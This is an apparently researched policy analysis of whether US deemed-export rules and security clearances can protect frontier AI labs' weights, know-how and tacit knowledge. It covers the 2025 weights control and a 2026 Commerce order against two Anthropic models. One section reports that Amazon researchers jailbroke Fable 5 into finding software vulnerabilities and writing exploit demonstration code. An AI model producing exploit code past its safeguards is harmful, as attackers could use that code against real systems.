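# Could deemed-export rules and security clearances govern tacit knowledge inside frontier AI labs?

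## What AI labs know and the two legal regimes that might guard it

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have technical knowledge of commercial and military value, and many of the staff who have this knowledge are not US citizens. US law has two established ways to keep technical knowledge from foreign governments: export controls and security clearances. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. They also apply within the United States. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as an export to that employee's country, known as a deemed export. A security clearance is a government finding that a person may receive classified information, but the person must also need the information for a government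 purpose.

Officials developed both regimes around things they could put on a list or stamp as classified, such as machine tools and missile drawings. Some of an AI lab's knowledge fits that description, but much of it is habit and judgment spread across hundreds of people who talk to each other all day. Whether either regime could work there depends a lot on which kind of knowledge it has to protect.

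### Four kinds of knowledge

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the weights and the model's architecture together as the entire working model. An insider or a hacker can steal weights by copying the file that stores them, but the file is large, so the lab has some chance of noticing. Outsiders can also imitate a model through its public product by distillation, in which they send it an enormous number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this.

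Written know-how includes training code, configuration files and experiment logs. A configuration file that sets the mix of data for a training run may be only a few kilobytes long but reflect months of trials. Someone can take it out on a laptop, send it in a chat message or photograph it on a screen, and its size would not draw attention.

Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that a person has but has not written down. For example, an engineer who sees the error rate jump halfway through a training run may suspect a bad batch of data rather than a faulty chip, because something similar happened last year. Engineers take this knowledge with them when they change jobs, and they share a little of it in casual conversation with people outside the lab. A lab's training know-how consists of its written and tacit knowledge about building models.

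Safety secrets are information about how a model's safeguards work or fail, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. One example is a prompt that reliably gets past a model's filter on biological weapons. Someone can take it out of the lab in a test report, but it may also be short enough to memorise.

### A laser that nobody could build from paper

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. People can recognise a face among thousands, for example, without being able to say how. The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) gave a definition that is easier to apply to laboratories. He defined tacit knowledge as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been, set out" in formulae, diagrams or verbal instructions.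 Some tacit knowledge is hard to write down, but some is unwritten because nobody took the trouble, or because the people who have it do not realise that it is important.

The classic evidence comes from a 1974 study by Collins. *The TEA Set* traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. The laser cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anybody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in early 1968, kept it classified for two years and announced it in 1970. By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one. He interviewed members of all seven, and later of the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain.

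Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone. Several had tried, using preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone from it. Four of the twelve knowledge transfers Collins mapped involved a person moving for the long term. Laboratories often failed even after a visit, then went back and asked again.

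The written instructions fell short partly because their authors withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article proves you have done the thing but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The more interesting gaps were the ones the authors did not know about. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes a large capacitor that had to sit close to the laser's top electrode. A builder who had seen a working laser would make a metal frame to hold it there. The circuit diagram was correct but did not show how long the wire could be, so a builder who had only the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work.

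Instructions could also be too exact. One source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One of the laboratories trying to build the laser found the shape impossible to make. But another filed its electrodes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. An editorial in Nature describes a similar case in which Western researchers spent years trying lubricants on a thread before they noticed that a member of the Russian group they were copying sometimes ran it across the bridge of his nose.

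This is a small study of one device, and Collins did not claim that building from written sources alone was impossible. One later article, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, was detailed enough that an American university laboratory was trying to build from it, though the laboratory began by phoning the authors. Secrecy also seems to have done little to delay laboratories that were already close to the same result. The Canadians had their more advanced laser by the autumn of 1968, while the work was still classified, and a French and a British laboratory were no more than six months behind them.

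It is debatable how much of this applies to AI, because software, unlike a laser, can be copied exactly. A thief with the weights, the code and enough chips can run the model without learning from its developers, and a configuration file records far more than a circuit diagram does. But the files are a poor record of why the team chose those settings, which of them matter, and what it tried before. Tacit knowledge therefore probably matters little for running a stolen model and a good deal more for building the next one. Nuclear weapons programmes offer larger-scale evidence on the same point.

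### The deemed-export rule, step by step

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the EAR. The core rule, in *Part 734*, is that releasing or otherwise transferring "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States is an export. Each main term has its own definition, and a disclosure can need a licence only if it meets all of them.

"Technology" is information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The definition, reproduced in *Technology Definitions* from the Pentagon's technology security office (DTSA), includes spoken communication as well as blueprints, models and formulae. *Export Controlled Technology*, a staff guide from the Stanford accelerator laboratory SLAC, lists design research among the stages of "development", so even early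 work is included. Most of what people in an AI lab tell each other about training a model would meet this definition. The deemed-export rules also cover source code, but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs.

The harder test is whether the technology is "required" for something on the Commerce Control List. Almost everything in the United States is "subject to the EAR", but that alone does not make a licence necessary. Technology usually needs a licence because it falls under a numbered list entry, an ECCN, which sets out what BIS controls and why. Under University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, BIS controls technology that is required for the development, production or use of a listed item. "Required" is narrower than "useful" and covers only the technology that is peculiarly responsible for achieving the controlled performance or function. A soldering course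 helps a missile engineer, for example, but teaching it does not require an export licence. Technology that belongs to no entry is classed as EAR99 and ordinarily needs no licence unless a separate prohibition applies to the destination, the recipient or the purpose.

A deemed export also requires a release, which happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange the technology in speech or writing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016, as the Harvard Law Review essay recounts, that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is the mere possibility of access. A foreign engineer who has permission to open a folder but never opens it has not received the technology. But under BIS rules, anyone who hands over a password knowing that it will lead to an unauthorised release needs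 the same permission as for the technology itself.

The recipient must be a foreign person, a category that excludes US citizens, including naturalised ones. It also excludes lawful permanent residents (green card holders) and protected individuals such as refugees, as the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* explains. The EAR lets a company tell any of these people anything without a licence, whatever their country of birth and however recently they arrived. The rule therefore applies mostly to people on temporary visas, such as students and skilled workers.

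BIS treats sharing technology with a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, so the company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to Canada. The test is easy to apply because it relies on documents, but it does not depend on whether the engineer still has family, money or loyalties in Iran.

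Two exclusions can still take the information out of the EAR altogether. The first covers unclassified technology and software that are "published", meaning available to the public without restriction, such as in a library, at an open conference or on a website. Published encryption software and some files for making firearms have special treatment. A manuscript sent to a co-author or a journal's reviewers also qualifies if the author intends to make it public. The second exclusion, for fundamental research, covers work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish, provided they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

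A company can do fundamental research, but under a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, the results become subject to the EAR once the company decides to keep them proprietary. Frontier labs keep most of their training methods proprietary, so they have to work through every step above for those methods. Oddly, a lab that instead posts a method online for everyone, including Chinese laboratories, may discuss it freely with its foreign staff.

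BIS can also impose licence requirements without changing the control list. It does this by sending a company an is-informed letter, usually in confidence, specifying which exports now need a licence. In June 2026 it used such a letter to order Anthropic to keep two models from all foreign nationals.

### Security clearances

The clearance system starts with an official classifying information. Under Executive Order 13526, the main order on classification since 2009, an official with the proper authority must find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The severity of the expected damage determines whether the information is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The information must also concern a subject on the order's list, which includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the government must own or control it, or have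 produced it or had it produced.

That last condition is a real obstacle to classification in AI. A model that a company trains with its own money on rented computers does not belong to the government, and officials cannot ordinarily classify it just because it has become important. They could classify a government evaluation of the model, or the company's work under a classified contract. Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate statute with a much broader scope.

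To read classified information, a person needs eligibility and a need to know, as well as a signed non-disclosure agreement. Eligibility is what people usually mean by "a clearance". The applicant fills in a long questionnaire on past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and debts. Investigators check the answers, and an official weighs the result against guidelines that range from foreign influence to drug use. Need to know is a separate requirement that applies even to people with a Top Secret clearance. Someone who already holds the information decides whether the person requires a particular document to do a job for the government.

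Only US citizens can get full eligibility for access to classified information. Executive Order 12968, from 1995, lets an agency give limited access to a non-citizen with special expertise, for a specific project, if there are compelling reasons. The person can see nothing above the level the United States would release to their own country, and investigators must be able to cover the previous ten years of their life. For a researcher from China, the first condition rules out almost all access.

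So the two regimes have different triggers. Under the deemed-export rule, what matters is that controlled technology passes to a foreigner; if everyone in the room is a citizen or a permanent resident, the rule has no application and nobody has to vet anybody. Classification binds every reader, and a citizen born in Ohio needs a clearance like anyone else. The lines also fall in different places for the same staff:

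| Member of staff | Deemed-export rule | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen, by birth or naturalisation | Outside the rule | Eligible, after investigation |
| Lawful permanent resident | Outside the rule | Limited access at most |
| Refugee with protected status | Outside the rule | Limited access at most |
| Engineer on a work visa | Inside the rule | Limited access at most |

The two regimes overlap in one part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules. A company abroad that lawfully holds US technology can sometimes share it with an employee from a third country without a further licence, and a security clearance from the host government is one of the safeguards that can qualify the employee. This allowance applies only to employers outside the United States, so it does not cover a foreign engineer working in San Francisco.

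### One engineer, three disclosures

Suppose an engineer at a San Francisco lab is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. Over three days, she receives a copy of an unreleased model's weights, reads the log of the training run that produced the model, and learns from a colleague why an earlier run failed.

Handing over the weights is probably a release of technology. The Harvard Law Review essay takes that view, citing the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. One could argue instead that weights are numbers for a machine to run and so resemble object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out. BIS treated weights as technology in January 2025, when it added them to the control list under a technology entry, ECCN 4E091. It has since removed that entry with effect from 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. The Bureau of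 Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the rule that created the entry as never enforced. No entry now names model weights, so under the ordinary rules the lab can give a Chinese citizen the complete file without a licence, unless BIS has sent the lab a letter.

The log is not controlled technology either, though for a slightly different reason. It counts as technology because it is written information for developing a model, and her reading it counts as a release. But the model is not a listed item, so nothing in the log can be "required" for one. The log would be controlled if it contained controlled information about something else, such as the design of a listed advanced chip. A safety report might be riskier to show her than the log. If testers had got the model to explain how to produce a listed chemical or pathogen, the transcript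 could contain technology that BIS controls under the entries for those items. Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's outputs might count as technology for similar reasons.

Wednesday's conversation is an oral exchange, so it is a release just as the log was, and again no listed item is behind it. If BIS did list frontier models and the technology for developing them, the conversation would be harder to control than the other two. The lab could lock the weights, restrict the folder with the logs, and check afterwards who had opened them. But the colleague would have to judge before speaking whether the answer was "required" for the model's listed performance. Some of the laser builders could not have made that judgment, because they did not know which features made their own lasers work. If she sits beside that colleague for six months and gradually learns which odd-looking runs to stop,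 it is hard to say when the release happened, or even to be sure that what she has learned is "information".

None of the three items is classified, so she needs no clearance for any of them. If BIS had listed all three, her colleagues could share them with her without a licence once her green card arrived, but she would need a licence to pass them on to a foreign person, whether in San Francisco or Beijing. If the government had classified them, the green card would make almost no difference, because she couldn't apply for full eligibility until she became a citizen.

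## The 2025 rule on model weights

Between January 2025 and November 2026, one entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, named model weights. It was the first written US export control on AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it in the last week of the Biden administration as part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a long rule that mostly concerned the chips used to train AI and is usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. No company had to comply with the part on weights, because the Trump administration dropped the rule two days before the compliance date. But officials had spent about a year working out with other agencies how to keep frontier models from foreign adversaries, and they decided to put almost no restrictions on the labs' own foreign employees.

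### What the entry covered

Entry 4E091 covered the "parameters" (weights) of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations. Exporting them required a licence for every destination, including close allies.

BIS then relaxed the licence requirement for 18 partner countries: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and eleven others in Europe. A licence exception let companies send weights to organisations based there without applying. Those organisations could also store weights in third countries if the data centre met strict security conditions, though not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. If an export to a partner country still needed an application, officials would presume approval. They would presume denial for companies with headquarters anywhere else, so a Swiss, Polish or Indian company faced the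 same presumption as a Chinese one. The rule also applied to weights trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules.

Open models were outside the entry because their weights are published. So was any closed model less capable than the best open one, because nobody would bother to steal a model when they could download a better one. A closed model built on top of an open one also stayed outside unless the developer had added a great deal of training, at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. (The rule's introduction gives 2 × 10²⁵, apparently by mistake.)

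The drafters chose to control weights because they thought a thief could do little without them. A model's architecture and code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train, but an untrained model produces meaningless output. A thief with only the code would need thousands of advanced chips, which the same rule restricted, to train a replacement. Stealing the weights would give the thief the model's abilities permanently and make its safeguards easier to remove.

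### Counting to 10²⁶

The entry includes a short derivation of the number of operations in training. A single neural network layer that connects I inputs to O outputs has N = I × O weights. To process one item of training data, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight, or 2N. It then works backwards through the layer to calculate how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. Training therefore takes 6N operations for one item and 6ND for D items.

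In a language model, the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with a trillion parameters (10¹²) trained on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10¹³) takes

6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is just over the line. With 16 trillion tokens the total is 9.6 × 10²⁵, and the entry does not apply. The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of them at a time, so a trillion-parameter model of that kind could train on far more text before it reached the threshold.

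BIS picked 10²⁶ operations partly because the weights of models below that figure were already stored all over the world, and similar models were available from foreign developers. It called computing power a reasonable proxy for performance and left room for better measures later. The proxy gets worse as training methods improve. A lab that finds methods needing only a quarter of the operations can match a 10²⁶ model with 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. The exclusion for models weaker than the best open one could only reduce the rule's coverage further. As open models improved, more closed models would fall outside the entry, and a note specified that the cut-off "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". The count also excludes the computing power a finished model uses to answer a question, which can greatly affect what it can do.

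The rule closed a loophole that would have let a developer stay under the threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. A small model trained mostly on unpublished data from a closed model that was itself trained with 10²⁶ operations would therefore also be over the threshold.

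### The exemption for a lab's own staff

A worldwide licence requirement would normally apply to deemed exports as well. Without an exemption, a lab in San Francisco would have needed a licence before an Indian or Chinese engineer could inspect its largest model's weights. BIS avoided this by exempting deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in the United States or a partner country. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces the legal text.

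The employee's nationality made no difference. The Chinese engineer in the earlier example could have received the complete weights on her first day, and the lab would not have had to vet her, keep a record or tell BIS. The phrase "permanent regular employees" comes from an older part of the EAR, where it covers people employed for at least a year and some long-term contractors who work full time for the company. Most interns, visiting researchers and outside safety testers would not have qualified. A lab could still have let them use the model through an ordinary interface, because the rule put no new limits on that access.

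The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not explain the exemption, but the rest of the rule suggests possible reasons. BIS described its approach as one that "focuses on the physical locations of model weights". An engineer who reads weights on the lab's own servers does not move them. If she copied them to a server in Shanghai, that would be an ordinary export, and the exemption would not apply. BIS also cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress tied national security to US leadership in science and engineering. A rule that shut foreign engineers out of their own projects would have been hard to reconcile with that view. BIS may also have wanted to limit paperwork. It expected about 800 extra submissions from the entire rule, including everything on chips, and licensing lab staff individually could have added many more.

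Companies did have to vet everyone with unescorted access if they wanted to store controlled weights in data centres outside the partner countries. They had to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country, and look more closely at anyone who had worked for a company based in one. This test is very different from the one in the deemed-export rule. A naturalised American who once served in the Chinese army would fail it, while a Chinese citizen who had only ever worked in California could pass. It seems a better guide to who might be under pressure from a foreign government, but it takes far more work than checking a passport.

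### Know-how, code and safety secrets

The same data-centre conditions contained the rule's only real protection for training know-how. Operators had to give "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" the same high level of computer security as the weights. That would have protected files on a server, but not what engineers remembered or told each other.

Entry 4E091 covered only model parameters. For advanced chips, the control list also covers the technology for developing and producing them, but BIS wrote no equivalent for models. Even with the entry in force, a lab could have shown any foreign person its training logs and unpublished training code, or explained why a run had failed. The drafters worried about thieves removing safeguards from stolen weights, but a lab could have shared prompts that defeat the safeguards of a model still in the lab, unless their contents were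 controlled for some other reason.

This follows from the drafters' theory that chips were the bottleneck and that know-how is of limited use without enough of them. The theory is weaker for a foreign company that already has a large supply, since better methods would let it get more out of every chip. The drafters half-acknowledged this when they wrote that closed models were ahead of open ones partly because of "proprietary algorithmic advances", which gave developers more capability from the same computing power. Those advances are training know-how, and the rule let labs share them with anyone.

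### The gentler rule for quantum and chip engineers

Four months earlier, in September 2024, BIS had put new controls on quantum computers and on the technology for gate-all-around transistors (GAAFET), a design for the most advanced chips. Companies in both fields already employed foreign specialists who would have needed licences to do their jobs, so BIS tried something between a licence and an exemption.

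BIS let companies go on sharing certain newly controlled technology and software with foreign employees and contractors who had access to it and were employed on 6 September 2024 (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). This exemption did not cover GAAFET technology for staff from two country groups that include China and Russia. BIS issued a general licence for those staff, which companies can use without applying if they file annual reports.

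The rule gave new hires in chip work much less relief. Orrick's *U.S. Joins Allies to Impose Export Controls on Quantum Computing* (2024) says that releasing GAAFET technology to anyone who joined after 6 September still required a licence, whatever the person's nationality. The rule therefore put most of its burden on recruitment.

The rule was less strict for quantum companies. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the general licence also let them share quantum technology with people from the restricted country groups, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set no cut-off date for hiring. The companies again had to report every year, and could not use the licence for anyone under export sanctions. BIS said that the reports would give the government "necessary visibility and oversight". In the rule, it also asked companies what would happen if it withdrew the general licence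 and applied the deemed-export requirement to quantum items in full.

A US company that hired a Chinese citizen in early 2025 could share quantum technology with her if it reported doing so, but it needed an individual licence to share GAAFET technology. It needed neither a licence nor a report to share frontier model weights. The quantum arrangement looks the most promising of the three for an AI lab, because officials would learn which foreign staff had access to the weights and nobody would have to stop work while waiting for a licence. It would be less useful for tacit knowledge, because a yearly report can record who worked on a project but not what they learned there.

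### How the rule ended

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was abandoning the Diffusion Rule. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce it, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, and promised a simpler replacement and a Federal Register notice formalizing the rescission.

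That announcement did not legally end the rule, though many accounts treat it as if it did. Commerce "announced" a rescission in the web version of its press release but had only "initiated" one in the PDF version. In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a final rule meant to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule, then withdrew it on 13 March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

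Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement counted as a rule that Congress could review. GAO's decision of 12 May, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found that the Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce finishes rescinding it, so Congress could not yet review the planned rescission. But GAO found that the blanket decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which BIS was legally required to send to Congress before it could take effect. According to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS had not done so.

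For about 18 months, entry 4E091 and its exemption for employees were valid law, though nobody enforced the entry. Both were still in the regulations in June 2026, when BIS sent Anthropic its letter, which at first had no such exemption. BIS removed the entry that November.

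## The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, including its own employees. The government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model, as Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The order lasted 18 days. It is the closest the deemed-export rule has come to being tested inside a frontier lab, although officials seem to have written the order mainly with customers in mind.

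### From the first letter to the last

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong protections against use in cyberattacks, and anyone could sign up for it. Mythos 5 had fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. Until further notice, Anthropic had to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick expressly included deemed exports and deemed re-exports. A deemed re-export happens abroad, for example when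 a London office shows US technology to an Indian engineer. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

Anthropic switched off both models for everybody within hours of the order, although Lutnick had not ordered a shutdown. He had explained how to apply for licences, and in theory the company could have kept serving Americans in the United States while it applied for everyone else. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Checking their location would not have been enough, because a French student in Boston is also a foreign person.

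Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials the following Monday, and they talked almost every day after that. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios quotes in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to share Mythos 5 with the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that he had found the safeguards appropriate, but did not say what had changed. According to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the approved organisations were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

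The second letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. For four days, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could therefore use Mythos 5 without a licence but needed one for Fable 5, even though Fable 5 had more safeguards. Since the underlying model was the same, she could presumably have studied its weights as Mythos 5 but not as Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. None of these conditions concerns employees, so Anthropic did not have to promise to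 vet its foreign staff or to keep any of them away from the weights.

### "Foreign person" and "foreign national"

Most people learned of the order from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which it posted the same evening. Anthropic described a directive to suspend access by any "foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Much of the press repeated the phrase "foreign national".

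"Foreign national" ordinarily means anyone who is not a US citizen. Lutnick's letter used the EAR's narrower term, "foreign person", which excludes green card holders and protected refugees. An Indian researcher with a green card working in San Francisco might therefore have concluded from Anthropic's statement that she had lost the right to use the models, even though the letter did not apply to her there.

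In another respect the letter was broader than the statement, because Lutnick required a licence for any destination as well as for any foreign person. Read literally, this meant Anthropic also needed a licence to send the models to an American working in Paris. A company incorporated abroad also counts as a foreign person, regardless of its staff's nationality.

Commerce itself switched terms in the second letter, which exempted "foreign national employees". The switch did no harm because an exemption for all foreign nationals also covers foreign persons, a smaller group. In a restriction, however, the choice of term can determine whether an employer tells a permanent resident to stop work.

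### Why the government acted

Lutnick gave little explanation in the first letter. He cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in Dawn, 2026). Anthropic learned from talking to officials that they believed someone had found a "jailbreak", a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

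The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Rozenshtein recounts that Sacks said the jailbreak enabled "the operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

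Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. It did not think any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if a finding like this justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set up a fair and transparent process.

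The dispute was largely about whether the jailbreak helped an attacker do anything new. Anthropic later tested this and found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic also reported that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published a technical response that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's account. While the restrictions were in place, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Commerce to lift them.

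Some people suspected that the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models from other developers. That difference in treatment is suspicious but proves little, because Anthropic would also have been the obvious target if it was the only company that had refused a request to withdraw a model.

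Officials were worried that outsiders would get past the safeguards on a public product. Neither side's argument had much to do with foreign employees, and officials do not seem to have accused anyone at Anthropic of passing information abroad. The order probably covered foreign staff because Commerce required a licence for every foreign person, which brought them under the existing deemed-export rule.

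### Two provisions that fit badly

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises Commerce to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the statute's procedure. In their twelve-question letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they interpreted section 4817 as requiring interagency review and public notice before officials can treat something as an emerging technology. They asked what entitled Commerce to skip those steps, if it had done so.

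Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July, saying that there had been no interagency review of the order and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that BIS does not necessarily consult them in the same way before it sends an is-informed letter. This may be a fair account of how BIS handles such letters, but the House members had asked about the procedure for identifying an emerging technology. Congress could require that procedure regardless of how Commerce announces the result.

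The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The provision was useful to Commerce because it applies to any item subject to the EAR, so the models did not have to be on the control list. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding a risk.

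The order applied to foreigners from every country, although the provision concerns the intelligence services of certain countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has often used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Commerce could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer is unlikely to open an account under his own name and might well use one in Singapore. That is a decent argument for caution about anonymous customers, but it is much weaker for a Canadian engineer on Anthropic's payroll, because the company knows who she is and can look into her background.

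It is also unclear what item Commerce thought it was controlling. Mayer Brown points out that the abandoned entry covered model weights, whereas Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves. Lutnick also did not identify any controlled product that the models were needed to develop, make or use. Reading "the models" to mean the weights would change little for the staff who work on them, but a great deal for customers, who never receive the weights.

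### Whether using a model releases it

Fable 5 customers send questions and receive answers over the internet, while the model's weights, architecture and source code stay on servers that Anthropic controls. A foreign customer in the United States would need a licence under the deemed-export rule only if that exchange counted as a release of technology or source code.

BIS's earlier opinions suggest that it does not. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. Companies across the industry have relied on those opinions, according to Mayer Brown, and all three were still on the BIS website in June. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this authority.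 The bill is limited evidence of what existing law means because only one chamber has passed it, but Commerce would have more difficulty dismissing its own published opinions.

Commerce's best answer is probably that a foreign lab could obtain some of Fable 5's abilities without stealing anything, by training its own model on Fable 5's replies, a process called distillation. Commerce could quote Anthropic's own warnings about this. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that the department will make this argument and compares distillation with reconstructing source code from object code. A patient engineer can do that, but the deemed-export rule still does not cover object code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

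A single reply about a spreadsheet formula reveals almost nothing about how Fable 5 works. Even if a court accepted that mass querying amounts to a release, that would justify restricting accounts whose activity resembles a distillation campaign, but not requiring a foreign user to have a licence to ask one question.

The Harvard essay mentions another possible defence, the EAR's exclusion for published software. It could apply only to Fable 5, because Mythos 5 had gone to selected partners. Anthropic would also have trouble combining this defence with the argument that users never receive the model, because in that case it has not published the model to them. But the exclusion is a problem for Commerce too. If using Fable 5 releases its technology, then Anthropic had been releasing it since 9 June to anyone who signed up, and that begins to look like publication.

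Rozenshtein's idea of treating dangerous answers as technology in their own right would avoid this difficulty, since the user clearly receives the answer. However, Lutnick's letter named two models, not a category of answers. Such a control would also cover only the harmful answers that get past the safeguards. To justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to rely on, which was the factual point it and Anthropic disagreed about.

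Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that what crosses borders is "access to capability rather than possession of technology". The deemed-export rule, however, is about someone acquiring technology, and the ordinary user of a chatbot does not acquire the model. Congress could decide to control access to capability, and it may have good reasons to.

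### The case for controlling staff

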